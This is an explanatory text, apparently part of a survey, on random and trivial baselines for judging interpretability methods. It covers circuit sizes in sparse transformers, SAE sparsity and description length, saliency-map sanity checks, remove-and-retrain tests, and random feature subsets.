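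The safest approach is to report the whole curve of faithfulness against explanation size, with a random control at each size. If methods must be compared at a single size, the explanation's intended use should determine it. For example, a hospital display with room for six measurements justifies a comparison at six features.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* compares circuit sizes across a range of losses. The researchers trained transformers in which most weights are exactly zero, down to about one non-zero weight in a thousand. They then searched these models for the smallest circuit that reached a target loss on each of 20 simple Python tasks, such as choosing the quotation mark that closes a string. The default target was 0.15, but they also varied it. At any given loss, circuits in a weight-sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary dense model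 that predicts text equally well, so the advantage does not depend on the choice of 0.15.

Matching takes more work when the searches end at different levels of faithfulness. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) compared circuits in a dense image transformer with circuits in copies pruned of 70% or 90% of their weights. Each circuit had to reproduce its own model's decisions about one ImageNet class. Zhang measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance, and trimmed the circuits to the lowest κ that any model's circuit reached. For the American alligator, the dense model's circuit initially had a κ of 0.72 and contained 16.7% of the model's nodes (its individual units). Trimming it to match the lowest κ, 0.68, left 15.8% of the nodes. Without the trimming, the dense model would have looked more complex partly because its circuit was more faithful.

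### When counts are not comparable

Zhang's main result depends on whether circuit size is measured in weights or nodes. The pruned models' circuits contained about a third as many weights as the dense model's at 70% pruning and about a ninth as many at 90%. But they contained slightly more nodes. The dense model's circuits averaged 15.0% of all nodes, and the pruned models' circuits were 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points larger. Pruning had removed weights throughout the model, so any set of nodes would have contained fewer weights.

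This raises a question about the 16-fold advantage, because that study counts connections (non-zero weights between nodes). The post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* argues that sparse weights naturally lead to sparse circuits if the units are neurons and residual-stream entries. Zhang's models are a counterexample when nodes are counted, although they became sparse only after training. An Anthropic fellow's replication counted nodes in small language models that were sparse from the start. All three sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two of the three tasks, and two of them did on the third. The advantage therefore doesn't come only from counting connections, but it may be less general than the 16-fold figure suggests.

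Comparisons between SAE latents and neurons have a similar problem. Suppose one explanation uses 100 of an SAE's 65,000 latents and another uses 100 of a layer's 14,000 neurons. The counts are equal, but the shares are 0.15% and 0.71%, which makes the SAE look almost five times sparser only because it has more latents in total. A researcher could lower the share further by adding latents that never activate. The choice between counts and shares therefore matters for claims such as Arora and colleagues' conclusion that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs.

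L0 also counts latents per token, while circuit size usually refers to a whole task. On a 20-token prompt, an SAE with an L0 of 60 could use from 60 to 1,200 different latents, depending on how many recur. In the weight-sparse study, a node in the circuit is included at every token position but counts once. Counting it separately at each position would make the circuit up to 20 times larger on a 20-token prompt.

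Error terms can hide even more. An SAE's reconstruction is imperfect, so some circuit studies add back the difference between the real activations and the reconstruction as an extra node. This node counts as one unit, just like a latent. But each latent contributes one number times a fixed direction, while the error term may be an arbitrary list of 2,000 numbers and can carry anything the SAE missed. A circuit of 50 latents and one error node is therefore not comparable to a circuit of 51 neurons. Researchers should at least report how much faithfulness remains when they also ablate the error node.

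### Description length as a common currency

One way to put different units on the same scale is to ask how many bits it takes to write the explanation down. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, imagine sending a network's activations to someone in two parts: the latent activations for every token, and the SAE's directions, which the receiver needs to rebuild the network's activations. The directions take up the same number of bits however many tokens there are, so on a large dataset the first part makes up nearly all of the message. It has to specify which latents are active and how strongly. With D latents and B bits for each activation, its length per token is at most about:

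Description length = L0 × (B + log₂ D)

With B = 7, the 100 latents from the previous example take about 2,299 bits and the 100 neurons take about 2,077. The neurons now require about 10% fewer bits because identifying one of 14,000 units takes fewer bits than identifying one of 65,000.

Description length also penalises an SAE for being too sparse. Ayonrinde and colleagues compare three ways of sending GPT-2's activations for one token. Sending all 768 numbers directly takes 5,376 bits. A typical SAE, with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65, takes 1,405 bits. At the extreme, an SAE could have one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens, so that L0 is 1. They give 13,993 bits for this case, but that figure multiplies the two terms in the bracket, which the formula adds. The correct figure is 2,006 bits, so the typical SAE still gives the shortest description, but by a much smaller margin.

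Another of their examples shows how an SAE can lower its L0 by adding a redundant latent. Suppose that two concepts, A and B, are each present half the time, independently. An SAE with one latent for each has an L0 of 1. A second SAE has three latents, for "A only", "B only" and "both", each active a quarter of the time. It reconstructs the activations equally well and has an L0 of 0.75. If each latent's on-off pattern is coded separately, the first SAE needs 2 bits and the second needs 2.43, so choosing by description length would select the simpler, two-latent SAE.

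This measure is only valid for comparing explanations with the same reconstruction error, but in the GPT-2 example the SAE explains 93% of the variance while the other two are exact. The result also depends on the number of bits per activation. With 3 bits instead of 7, the SAE's advantage over sending all the numbers falls from 3.8 times to 2.0 times.

Ignoring the bits needed to describe the directions is not always safe either. At 7 bits per number, the directions of the GPT-2 SAE take up about 134 million bits, and the saving exceeds this only after about 34,000 tokens. The directions' size is therefore negligible for a whole dataset but not for a task with a hundred short prompts. A short message also need not be understandable, so Ayonrinde and colleagues separately require that a reader can understand each latent without considering the others.

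### Better trade-offs, worse latents

Papers on new SAE designs usually plot L0 against reconstruction error or loss recovered and claim an improvement if the new curve is better. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested whether such gains carry over to other uses. They trained more than 200 SAEs on two small language models, covering seven designs, three widths and L0 from about 20 to 1,000, and scored them in eight ways.

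Loss recovered is one of the eight measures. Another tests how well a language model can predict where a latent activates, using its own description of what the latent responds to. Two more use labelled concepts. One measures how well a single latent predicts a concept, and the other measures how often a general latent fails to activate because a more specific one already encodes the same information. For instance, a latent for words beginning with S may not activate on "short" because the latent for "short" already encodes the first letter. The remaining four test whether changing some latents affects only the intended concept. For example, one tests whether the model can be made to place Paris in Japan while still connecting it with the French language.

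Matryoshka, a design that learns general and specific latents in a hierarchy, did best on five of the eight measures at typical L0 values of 40 to 200. But it did worse on the usual trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction than TopK and BatchTopK, two simpler designs that keep only the largest activations, so a researcher who looked only at that trade-off would have rejected it.

The results also depended on L0. The designs differed clearly on the trade-off below an L0 of 100, but most performed about equally between 100 and 500. Above 200, Matryoshka often lost its advantage on the other measures. Karvonen and colleagues therefore recommend training several SAEs with L0 values from 20 to 200, alongside directly comparable baselines. Many of their measures correlate strongly with L0, so an apparent improvement in a single comparison may only reflect a difference in sparsity.

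SAEs with the same L0 can differ in other ways. In a beta version of the benchmark, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) found that the original SAE design, ReLU, showed less absorption than the others. After they improved its training, it showed the most. They believe the first result was due to a large share of latents that never activated, which L0 does not reveal because it is an average count of active latents.

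The trade-off can even favour an SAE with the wrong latents over one with the right ones. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed this with artificial activations made from 50 known features, 11 of which were active on average. Knowing the features let them build a perfect SAE as an upper reference. When they limited L0 to 5, the perfect SAE had a mean squared error of 4.88, while an SAE trained with that limit had an error of 2.73, even though its latents mixed several features.

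A smaller example shows why mixing features can improve reconstruction. Suppose that feature B is always present, feature A is present half the time, their directions have length 1 and are at right angles, and the SAE can use only one latent. A latent for B alone has a squared error of 1 when A is present and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.5. A latent halfway between the two directions has a squared error of 0 when both features are present and 0.5 when only B is, for an average of 0.25. The mixed latent therefore has a lower reconstruction error, even though it represents neither feature correctly.

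In another experiment, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started an SAE at the correct solution and set L0 to 1.8 when the true value was 2. Training moved the SAE away from that solution. Setting L0 too high also caused mixing, but many latents remained correct, whereas setting it too low affected every latent.

Matching two SAEs on L0 isn't enough if the L0 is wrong for both, because the comparison may favor the one that mixes features more effectively. The right L0 for a real language model is unknown, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it from how much the latents' directions overlap, since mixing features makes the directions more similar. In two small language models, the overlap rose sharply below an L0 of about 200, and probes on a few latents also worked best near that value. They found that L0s below 100 were very common among public SAEs.

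Karvonen and colleagues, by contrast, call 50 to 150 a reasonable compromise across their measures. The overlap method cannot settle the disagreement, because its curve is nearly flat over a wide range in one of the models. It is better at ruling out values that are much too low.

### The nonsense-task control

Circuit searches have the same weakness. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, the Anthropic fellow's replication, tests whether small circuits with low loss reflect what the model does. In one task, the model completes sentences such as "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" or "she". The fellow changed the correct answers to "is" for male names and "when" for female names. Training would not be expected to teach the model this, but the search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did the task with over 95% accuracy. The real task needed about 10 nodes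 for a similar loss.

A search can do this because it has so many circuits to choose from. A model with 10,000 nodes has more than 10⁸⁷ different sets of 30. One commenter on the replication pointed out that you can get almost any result by removing nodes whose effects cancel in the right way.

The search can also exploit layer normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard size. When most nodes are gone, the activations shrink and layer normalisation amplifies what is left, so a few nodes can have the effect of many. Circuits became much larger when the fellow fixed the rescaling at its values in the full model. Zhang limited the same effect after finding that it made the pruned models' circuits look smaller than they should.

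Ablating nodes by replacing them with zeros usually gave much smaller circuits than replacing them with averages, so the fellow used zeros for the rest of the project. In hindsight, the fellow thought that averages might have given more faithful circuits, though with about 100 more nodes for the pronoun task. A commenter who had run similar experiments had generally found that averages gave smaller circuits.

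The clearest sign of unfaithfulness came from testing circuits on new inputs. In another task, the model completes sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him" or "her". The fellow searched for circuits using only sentences in which the two names had opposite genders. A circuit can succeed on these by matching the first name's gender, which is correct, or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender, which fails when both names have the same gender. The full model was right on 89% of opposite-gender sentences and 81% of same-gender ones, so it could not have relied on the second rule. Of 100 searches with different random starting points, 77 reached the target loss, but many of the resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender sentences, so the loss did not distinguish them from circuits that behaved like the model.

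Researchers can use a nonsense task as a random control for any circuit search. They keep the inputs, search procedure and target loss the same, and change only the correct answers, to something the model has no reason to compute. The number of nodes needed for the nonsense task is a baseline for judging the size of the real circuit. If the nonsense task needs 30 nodes, a real circuit of 10 nodes is some evidence, but one of 40 nodes would be very little.

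The fellow's version is fairly lenient, because the model distinguishes male from female names and only the final words are arbitrary. A stricter version would also split the names into two arbitrary groups. Zhang's approach prevents part of the problem by requiring circuits to reproduce the model's own decisions, including its mistakes, which rules out tasks that the model cannot do.

One commenter on the replication objected that this was just the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large untrained network contains small subnetworks that can learn to perform as well as the whole. The commenter argued that searching through enough random pieces of metal will eventually turn up a usable screw, but a screw's shape can still reveal something about its purpose. The reply was that lottery-ticket subnetworks still go through training. The replication had cited earlier work that achieved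 good performance on vision tasks just by selecting parts of a network with random weights, without further training. The commenter accepted the correction.

The objection is partly right, because the model may use the circuit that the search found even if the search could have built another. The nonsense task shows only that small size and low loss are weak evidence that the model uses it. The fellow also says that the results concern the pruning method, not weight-sparse training itself. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) supports this distinction. It examines single weights, including those of a sparse and a dense model from the same replication project, and finds that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models are interpretable on their own, far more than in dense models.

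## Baselines for saliency heatmaps

A heatmap can score well without depending on the network. Photographs contain outlines, and photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, so a heatmap that marks edges or the centre will often cover the object that the network recognised. Beating random pixel scores doesn't rule this out, because random scores have no structure. A full comparison needs several baselines, each of which keeps some of the structure that can raise a heatmap's score regardless of what the network computes.

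| Baseline | How to make it | What it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | Draw a random number for each pixel | A score that any ranking would get |
| Smooth random scores | Blur the random numbers, or mark one random block | Credit for marking connected areas |
| Centre-weighted map | Score pixels by closeness to the middle | Credit for where photographers put objects |
| Edge detector | Score pixels by how sharply brightness changes around them | Credit for outlines |
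| Plain gradient | Compute the gradient once | Extra complexity that gains nothing |
| Same method, random weights | Explain an untrained copy of the network | Heatmaps that ignore what the network learned |
| Same method, shuffled labels | Explain a copy trained on wrong labels | Heatmaps that ignore how images relate to labels |

Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019) used three of these baselines to evaluate XRAI, a method that scores whole regions of an image. Their test starts from a blurred photograph and sharpens the highest-ranked areas first. It plots the network's probability for the original class against the image's compressed file size, which grows as the image sharpens. The score is the area under that curve, so higher is better.

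| Heatmap | ResNet-50 | Inception |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.445 | 0.278 |
| Edge detector | 0.473 | 0.403 |
| Plain gradient | 0.521 | 0.480 |
| Gradient-times-input | 0.315 | 0.298 |
| Integrated gradients (black image) | 0.515 | 0.530 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.760 | 0.703 |
| XRAI | 0.749 | 0.720 |

Gradient-times-input did worse than the edge detector on both networks, and worse than random scores on ResNet-50. Integrated gradients beat random scores comfortably, but on ResNet-50 it did no better than the plain gradient, which needs one backward pass instead of dozens. XRAI and Grad-CAM did best by far, but they are also the only methods in the table that mark large connected regions. The comparison has no smooth random map, so it is unclear how much of their lead comes from smoothness.

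### Scrambling the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) randomised a trained network's weights layer by layer, from the output down to the input, and measured how similar each method's heatmaps stayed to those for the trained network.

The heatmaps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when layers were randomized, as they should. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same heatmap however many layers were random. In one example, its heatmaps for a network trained on children's bone X-rays and for a network with random weights were virtually indistinguishable. A doctor could not use such a heatmap to find out what the trained network had learned.

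In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels. Their network memorised the shuffled labels, reaching more than 95% accuracy on the training images but only chance accuracy on new ones. Its weights therefore came from training but encoded no real relation between images and labels. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of each handwritten digit. The heatmaps from integrated gradients and gradient-times-input changed, mainly in the signs of their scores, but the digit remained visible. The researchers thought an analyst could mistake these heatmaps for legitimate ones.

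"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compares the methods that failed its randomization tests with edge detectors. A convolutional network slides small filters over the image, and even a filter with random weights responds differently at an edge than in a flat area. A heatmap of an untrained network can therefore trace the outline of a bird in the image.

### The similarity measure can decide the result

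A small example shows why gradient-times-input looks so stable. Take an image of six pixels, four black (0) and two white (1). Suppose that the gradients at the white pixels are 2 and 3 in the trained network and −3 and 1 in the random one. The black pixels get a score of zero in both cases, whatever their gradients are:

Trained: 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 3

Random: 0, 0, 0, 0, −3, 1

The rank correlation between the two heatmaps is 0.20, which suggests that the method depends heavily on the weights. If the researcher takes absolute values first, as many heatmap displays do, the correlation is 0.92, which suggests that the method hardly depends on them. Adebayo and colleagues found the same difference in real networks. For integrated gradients and gradient-times-input, the signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers, while the absolute values still looked much like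 the original.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, traced the stability to this multiplication by the input. When they removed it from integrated gradients and scrambled three layers of an image classifier, the heatmaps looked random, and the similarity score was about half that of the usual version. They recommend comparing heatmaps with and without the multiplication.

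Kokhlikyan and colleagues also found that the result for images did not carry over to text. With BERT, a language model they fine-tuned to classify film reviews, both versions of integrated gradients changed when they randomised the weights. Each word enters BERT as a long list of numbers, and the method adds up the scores for the whole list, so positive and negative scores tend to cancel and little of the input's pattern survives. But part of the difference between images and text comes from how they measured similarity. For images they mainly used structural similarity, which compares local patterns, and for text they mainly used cosine similarity, which takes account of sign. When they used signed rank correlation for both, it was close to zero for images as well as text.

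### Noise can pass for sensitivity

Most similarity measures also favour noisy heatmaps. Suppose two methods trace the same edges whether or not the network is trained, and the second also adds noise that changes with the weights. If the edges have variance 1 and the noise has variance 3, the correlation between the trained and random heatmaps is 1 for the first method and 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25 for the second. The noisy method seems far more sensitive to what the network has learned, although neither method's heatmaps reflect anything it has learned.

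In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) reduced the noise by averaging each heatmap over 50 slightly altered copies of the image. The heatmaps from gradient-based methods then stayed much more similar after randomisation, while those from guided backpropagation barely changed. The largest gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so noise explains some of the original differences but probably not most.

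One objection to the test by Adebayo and colleagues concerns the order in which they randomised the layers. When only the top layers are random, the lower layers still detect the same features, and strong activations there can continue to dominate the output. A faithful heatmap might then rightly stay similar to the original. Randomising every layer before comparing heatmaps avoids this problem.

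Random heatmaps expose a more basic flaw. They differ every time, so they have almost no similarity before and after randomisation, which is a perfect result on the test. Hedström and colleagues therefore tried a different measure, the relative rise in a heatmap's complexity after they randomise the whole network:

Rise = (complexity after − complexity before) / complexity before

Random heatmaps are about equally complex both times, so their rise in complexity is close to zero. They ranked lower on this measure than on the original test, but still not always last. In some settings, Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image) or a version of layer-wise relevance propagation scored slightly below them. Guided backpropagation now ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, the opposite of the 2018 conclusion.

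Researchers can use the scrambled network's heatmap as a baseline instead of measuring its similarity to the trained network's heatmap. They would run both heatmaps through the same removal test on the trained network. The difference in scores shows how much the learned weights contributed to the heatmap's faithfulness, which similarity alone doesn't measure.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much the unnatural images in removal tests affect accuracy. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour, the accuracy of ResNet-50 fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A network they trained from scratch on images damaged in the same way reached 63.5%, so most of the fall came from the images' unfamiliar appearance.

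Their benchmark, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), applies this to heatmaps. The researcher computes a heatmap for every training and test image, replaces the highest-scoring pixels with the mean colour, trains a new network on the modified images and measures its accuracy. Lower accuracy is better because it means the heatmap gave the informative pixels high scores. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each setting and used random scores and a Sobel filter (a standard edge detector) as baselines. The table shows the accuracy after they removed 90% of the pixels from photographs of food and birds.

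| Heatmap | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 84.5% | 66.7% |
| Random scores | 68.4% | 38.1% |
| Sobel filter | 69.6% | 44.3% |
| Plain gradient | 78.4% | 56.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 80.9% | 60.3% |
| Guided backpropagation | 75.7% | 59.8% |
| SmoothGrad | 83.1% | 65.0% |
| SmoothGrad, squared before averaging | 8.3% | 12.4% |
| VarGrad | 15.7% | 9.2% |

(The last three rows start from the plain gradient. VarGrad takes the variance over noisy copies of the image instead of the average.)

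The plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did much worse than random scores. Hooker and colleagues write that this holds at every level of removal, but in their full results guided backpropagation did slightly better than random when they removed only 10% of the pixels. Without retraining, the three methods had seemed to work, because accuracy fell quickly whichever pixels the researchers removed.

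Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels from the most positive score to the most negative, so after 90% removal the pixels left were those with the most negative scores. The network can be just as sensitive to those pixels, which probably helps to explain why the new network lost only 1.4 percentage points of accuracy when 90% of each food photograph was removed by SmoothGrad score. When the researchers squared the scores before ranking, which removes their signs, the three basic methods did slightly better than random. The result often quoted from this paper, that popular heatmaps are no better than chance, therefore depends on ranking pixels by signed scores.

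### What retraining measures

ROAR covers the pixels that a heatmap marks and trains a new network, which may rely on different features from the network that the heatmap explains. Suppose every X-ray in a dataset has the diagnosis printed in both bottom corners, and the original network uses only the left one. A correct heatmap marks the left corner. When ROAR covers that corner, the new network learns to use the right one, so accuracy stays the same and the correct heatmap gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem with redundant features and suggest removing more pixels and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy.

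An artificial dataset in the ROAR paper has a similar difficulty. It has 16 features, only four of which carry information about the label, and all 16 contain some shared noise. When the uninformative features were removed first, the original linear model's accuracy fell quickly, but retrained models lost no accuracy until informative features were removed too. The paper takes this as proof that the test needs retraining. But a linear model can use the uninformative features to subtract the shared noise from the others, and if it does, its output depends on them. In that case, the test without retraining correctly detected this dependence, while retraining showed that the label could be predicted equally well without those features. *GANMEX* (2020) similarly describes ROAR as more of an indicator of whether a method finds the key features of the dataset.

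The shape of the removed area can also reveal the class. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that detects whether an object is on the left or right of an image. A good heatmap marks the object, so removing the marked pixels leaves a hole on the left in one class and on the right in the other, and a retrained network can infer the class from the hole's position. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) had already noted that missing pixels provide this kind of cue.

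Random scores don't have this disadvantage, because the position of the holes has nothing to do with the class. This may partly explain why they beat the basic methods in ROAR. It would also fit the Sobel filter's results, since removing edges can leave a clear outline of the object. Rong and colleagues' version, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), fills the holes in a way that makes their shape hard to recover. It then skips the retraining, which reduces computation by 99%.

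### Smooth heatmaps need smooth controls

Neither version deals with smoothness. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, ran ROAR on photographs of 200 bird species with two random controls. One removed scattered pixels and the other removed a single random rectangle of the same total area.

| Share of image removed | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
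| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

A retrained network can often guess a missing pixel from its neighbours, but it cannot recover a whole bird hidden by a rectangle. A method that lowered accuracy to 10% would therefore look excellent compared with removing scattered pixels but poor compared with removing the rectangle, even though the rectangle contains no information about the network.

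They then blurred the heatmaps from real methods. Blurring uses only the heatmap, so it cannot add information about the network, but it improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. Grad-CAM was the main exception, probably because its heatmaps are already coarse. Across methods, the smoothness of the removed area accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy, depending on the dataset and the amount removed. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar effect for its own method, which matched Grad-CAM on ROAR only after its heatmaps were smoothed.

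The success of squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad is hard to interpret. Hooker and colleagues noticed that both methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels spread across the image. Their random baseline also removed scattered pixels, so the comparison doesn't show whether the two methods succeeded by finding what matters to the network or by removing connected areas.

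A single rectangle is a crude control, since at 90% it leaves only a thin strip of the photograph. Blurring random scores until they are as smooth as the method's heatmaps gives a closer match. Another option is to give each photograph the heatmap the method produced for a different photograph. This keeps the method's usual smoothness and its bias toward the centre, and removes only the match between heatmap and image.

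### Testing the metric with trivial heatmaps

*An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, 2023) uses trivial heatmaps to examine the evaluation metrics. It scores nine established methods and three trivial heatmaps (random scores, a Sobel filter and a centre-weighted map) on 14 metrics, using 2,000 images from each of ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

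| What the metrics assess | How the dummies ranked |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness (6 metrics) | Random ranked well on pixel flipping and on a version that removes patches, with ResNet-50. The centre map came first or last on another metric, depending on the dataset |
| Stability when the image changes slightly (3) | The centre map came first on two metrics. The Sobel filter was among the best on the third |
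| Change when the network or class changes (2) | Random ranked well. The Sobel filter and centre map ranked badly |
| Simplicity (3) | The centre map ranked badly |

A centre map should rank first on a test of stability alone, because it never changes. The faithfulness results are worrying, though, because none of the dummies is designed to find the pixels that matter to the network. No faithfulness metric consistently ranked all three dummies badly across the networks and datasets. The scores also varied with the replacement value, so one set of rankings was not enough to judge a metric.

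A random control therefore tests the metric as well as the method, as it did when random masking beat Grad-CAM in Wang and Wang's experiment. A second control with a different shape can help show whether the heatmap or the metric is at fault. Scattered pixels tend to score well without retraining, but a retrained network learns to cope with scattered damage, so connected areas score well instead. A researcher who uses only scattered random pixels will compare smooth heatmaps against a baseline that is too strong without retraining and too weak with it.

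### Random heatmaps on vision transformers

The same problem appeared when researchers moved from convolutional networks to vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. In *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024) evaluated ten explanation methods on three vision transformers and three datasets. On the four existing metrics they tried, random scores performed about as well as several advanced methods and sometimes beat them. Integrated gradients ranked best on the three metrics that remove the most important pixels first, and worst on the one that removes the least important pixels first.

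In one example, Wu and colleagues removed pixels from a photograph of a bird in steps of 10%, using two real heatmaps and a random one. Each time, the network's confidence had fallen by more than 90 percentage points once 30% of the pixels were gone. The remaining steps could barely change the score, so all three heatmaps looked good.

Their alternative, SaCo, removes groups of pixels separately instead of cumulatively. It sorts the pixels by importance, splits them into equal groups (ten by default), replaces one group at a time with the image's mean colour and records the drop in the network's confidence. It then compares every pair of groups. If the group with the higher total importance s causes at least as large a drop, the pair adds the difference in s to the score, and otherwise it subtracts it:

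SaCo = sum of ±(sᵢ − sⱼ) / sum of |sᵢ − sⱼ|

Suppose three groups have importance 6, 3 and 1, and removing them lowers confidence by 30, 10 and 20 points. Removing the first group lowers confidence the most, as its importance predicts, so its differences in importance from the other two, 3 and 5, are added. Removing the second lowers confidence less than removing the third, despite its higher importance, so their difference of 2 is subtracted. The score is (3 + 5 − 2)/(3 + 5 + 2) = 0.6. The maximum is 1, and random importance values give an average score of zero because each comparison is equally likely to go either way.

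In the experiments, random scores did come out near zero on all three datasets. On ImageNet, the best method, which combines gradients with the transformer's attention weights, reached 0.46. These weights control how much each patch draws on the others. Using only the last layer's attention weights gave 0.18, and adding gradients to them gave 0.38. Two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation scored 0.01 and 0.02, barely better than random. The older metrics had not made this clear.

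A score of zero for random heatmaps is necessary for this kind of metric, but it doesn't show that the rest of the scale is right. The symmetric relevance gain also gives random rankings an average of zero, but it still depends on the replacement value. SaCo depends on the size of the importance scores and on the number of groups. If each group in the example is a single pixel, squaring the importance scores changes them to 36, 9 and 1 and raises SaCo from 0.60 to 0.77, although the ranking and the network are the same. On ImageNet, a method called ATTCAT ranked sixth of ten under SaCo with five groups and second with 20.

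Removing groups one at a time also misses redundancy. If two groups each show the bird's head clearly enough, the network may need only one of them, so removing either alone will make little difference.

Wu and colleagues tested image classifiers published in 2021, so their scores don't show how well heatmaps work on today's much larger multimodal and language models. For text, the closest comparison is DeYoung and colleagues' FEVER result, in which choosing words by attention weight barely beat choosing them at random.

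## Baselines for feature selection

Feature selection keeps a few features and discards the rest, whereas a heatmap scores every feature. Global selection picks one subset for a whole dataset, such as six measurements a hospital would take from every patient. Per-input selection picks a new subset, or mask, for each example, so blood pressure might appear in one patient's explanation but not in another's.

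Researchers usually evaluate a global subset by training a new model on it and measuring the model's accuracy on new examples. As with ROAR, this measures how well the features predict the label, not whether an existing network relies on them. To explain that network, the researcher also has to run it on the chosen features alone.

### Comparison methods for both kinds of selection

For a global subset of k features, six comparison methods are useful:

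| Comparison method | How it works | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| Random subsets | Draw k features at random, many times | Whether the choice of features matters |
| All features | Keep everything | How much accuracy the selection loses, or gains by dropping noise |
| Univariate filter | Test each feature against the label separately and keep the k strongest | Whether it helps to consider features together |
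| Lasso | Fit a linear model with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero | Whether a nonlinear method was needed |
| Tree-based importance | Keep the features that contribute most to a collection of decision trees | Whether the method beats a standard tool that handles interactions |
| Principal components | Replace the features with k weighted mixtures of all of them | How much is lost by keeping single features instead of mixtures |

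Principal components are an upper reference for feature selection rather than a competing method, because computing even one component requires all 200 hospital measurements. They are a reliable upper reference only for reconstructing the data with a linear model. The components that vary most may have little to do with the label, so a good subset of the measurements can predict the label better than those components can.

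Lasso models can also serve as test cases, like the digit classifier that Wang and Wang used. A selection method that explains such a model should return only features with non-zero weights.

When a method selects features separately for each input, the random control draws a new mask of the same size for each example. Another useful baseline is a good global subset, which is chosen with a filter, lasso or trees and stays the same for every example. If this subset scores as well as the per-input masks, adapting the mask to each example brought no benefit. LIME, which also fits a simple model, is the closest per-input counterpart to lasso.

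### When random subsets do as well

Random subsets can be a strong baseline when the data has thousands of features. In *On the (In)Significance of Feature Selection in High-Dimensional Datasets*, Neekhra, Gupta and Chakrabarti (2025) trained random forests, which average many decision trees, on random subsets of 1 to 2,000 features. They used 30 datasets, most of which record the activity of thousands of genes in tissue samples. Random subsets equalled or beat the full set of features on 15 datasets and came within 2% or 5% of it on another 13. They report all 28 as datasets where small random subsets matched or beat the full set.

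They also contend that most published claims about important features in such data would fail this basic check. But in all five of their comparisons at equal size, the published selection was 7 to 13 percentage points more accurate:

| Data | Features kept | Published selection | Random subset | All features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCGA cancer data | 50 | 95.6% | 87.2% | 94.6% |
| Leukaemia | 35 | 86.0% | 79.0% | 94.3% |
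| Leukaemia | 51 | 98.6% | 86.0% | 94.3% |
| Leukaemia | 51 | 99.4% | 86.0% | 94.3% |
| Lung cancer | 5 | 67.9% | 58.6% | 68.9% |

(The leukaemia rows are selections from three different studies.)

A sixth comparison is more favourable to their argument, since 100 random genes came within 0.7 points of 500 selected ones. The researchers also combined models trained on different random subsets into ensembles. These beat the published selection in only two of the five cases in the table, and only by using more features. For example, an ensemble with 35 random genes per model reached 90.1% on the leukaemia data, compared with 86.0% for the 35 selected genes. But it combined nine models, so it could use up to 315 genes. No random ensemble scored above 96% on the same data, while the two selections of 51 genes reached 98.6% and 99.4%.

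Neekhra and colleagues suggest that random subsets do well because many features are redundant. Suppose any one of 400 genes out of 20,000 is enough to tell two tumours apart. The chance that a random subset of k genes contains at least one of them is about 1 − 0.98ᵏ, which is 10% for 5 genes, 64% for 50 and 98% for 200. A selection method can therefore beat a random subset by a wide margin with 5 genes, but barely with 200. If only four genes were informative, 200 random genes would include at least one of them about 4% of the time.

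A tie with random subsets is therefore expected when features are redundant and the subsets are large. The selected genes may still predict well, but the tie undermines any claim that those particular genes are special, for instance that they cause the disease. The tie counts against the method when a better selection was possible. If lasso clearly beats random subsets of 5 genes and a new method doesn't, the new method has failed at selection.

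### An autoencoder as the selector

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then reconstructs the input from them. Abid, Balin and Zou (2019), in *Concrete Autoencoders for Differentiable Feature Selection and Reconstruction*, turned the compressing half into a global selector that needs no labels. It has k units, each of which starts as a mixture of all the features and ends up as a single feature. The share of feature j in a unit's mixture is:

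Share of j = exp((log αⱼ + gⱼ)/T) / (sum of the same expression over all features)

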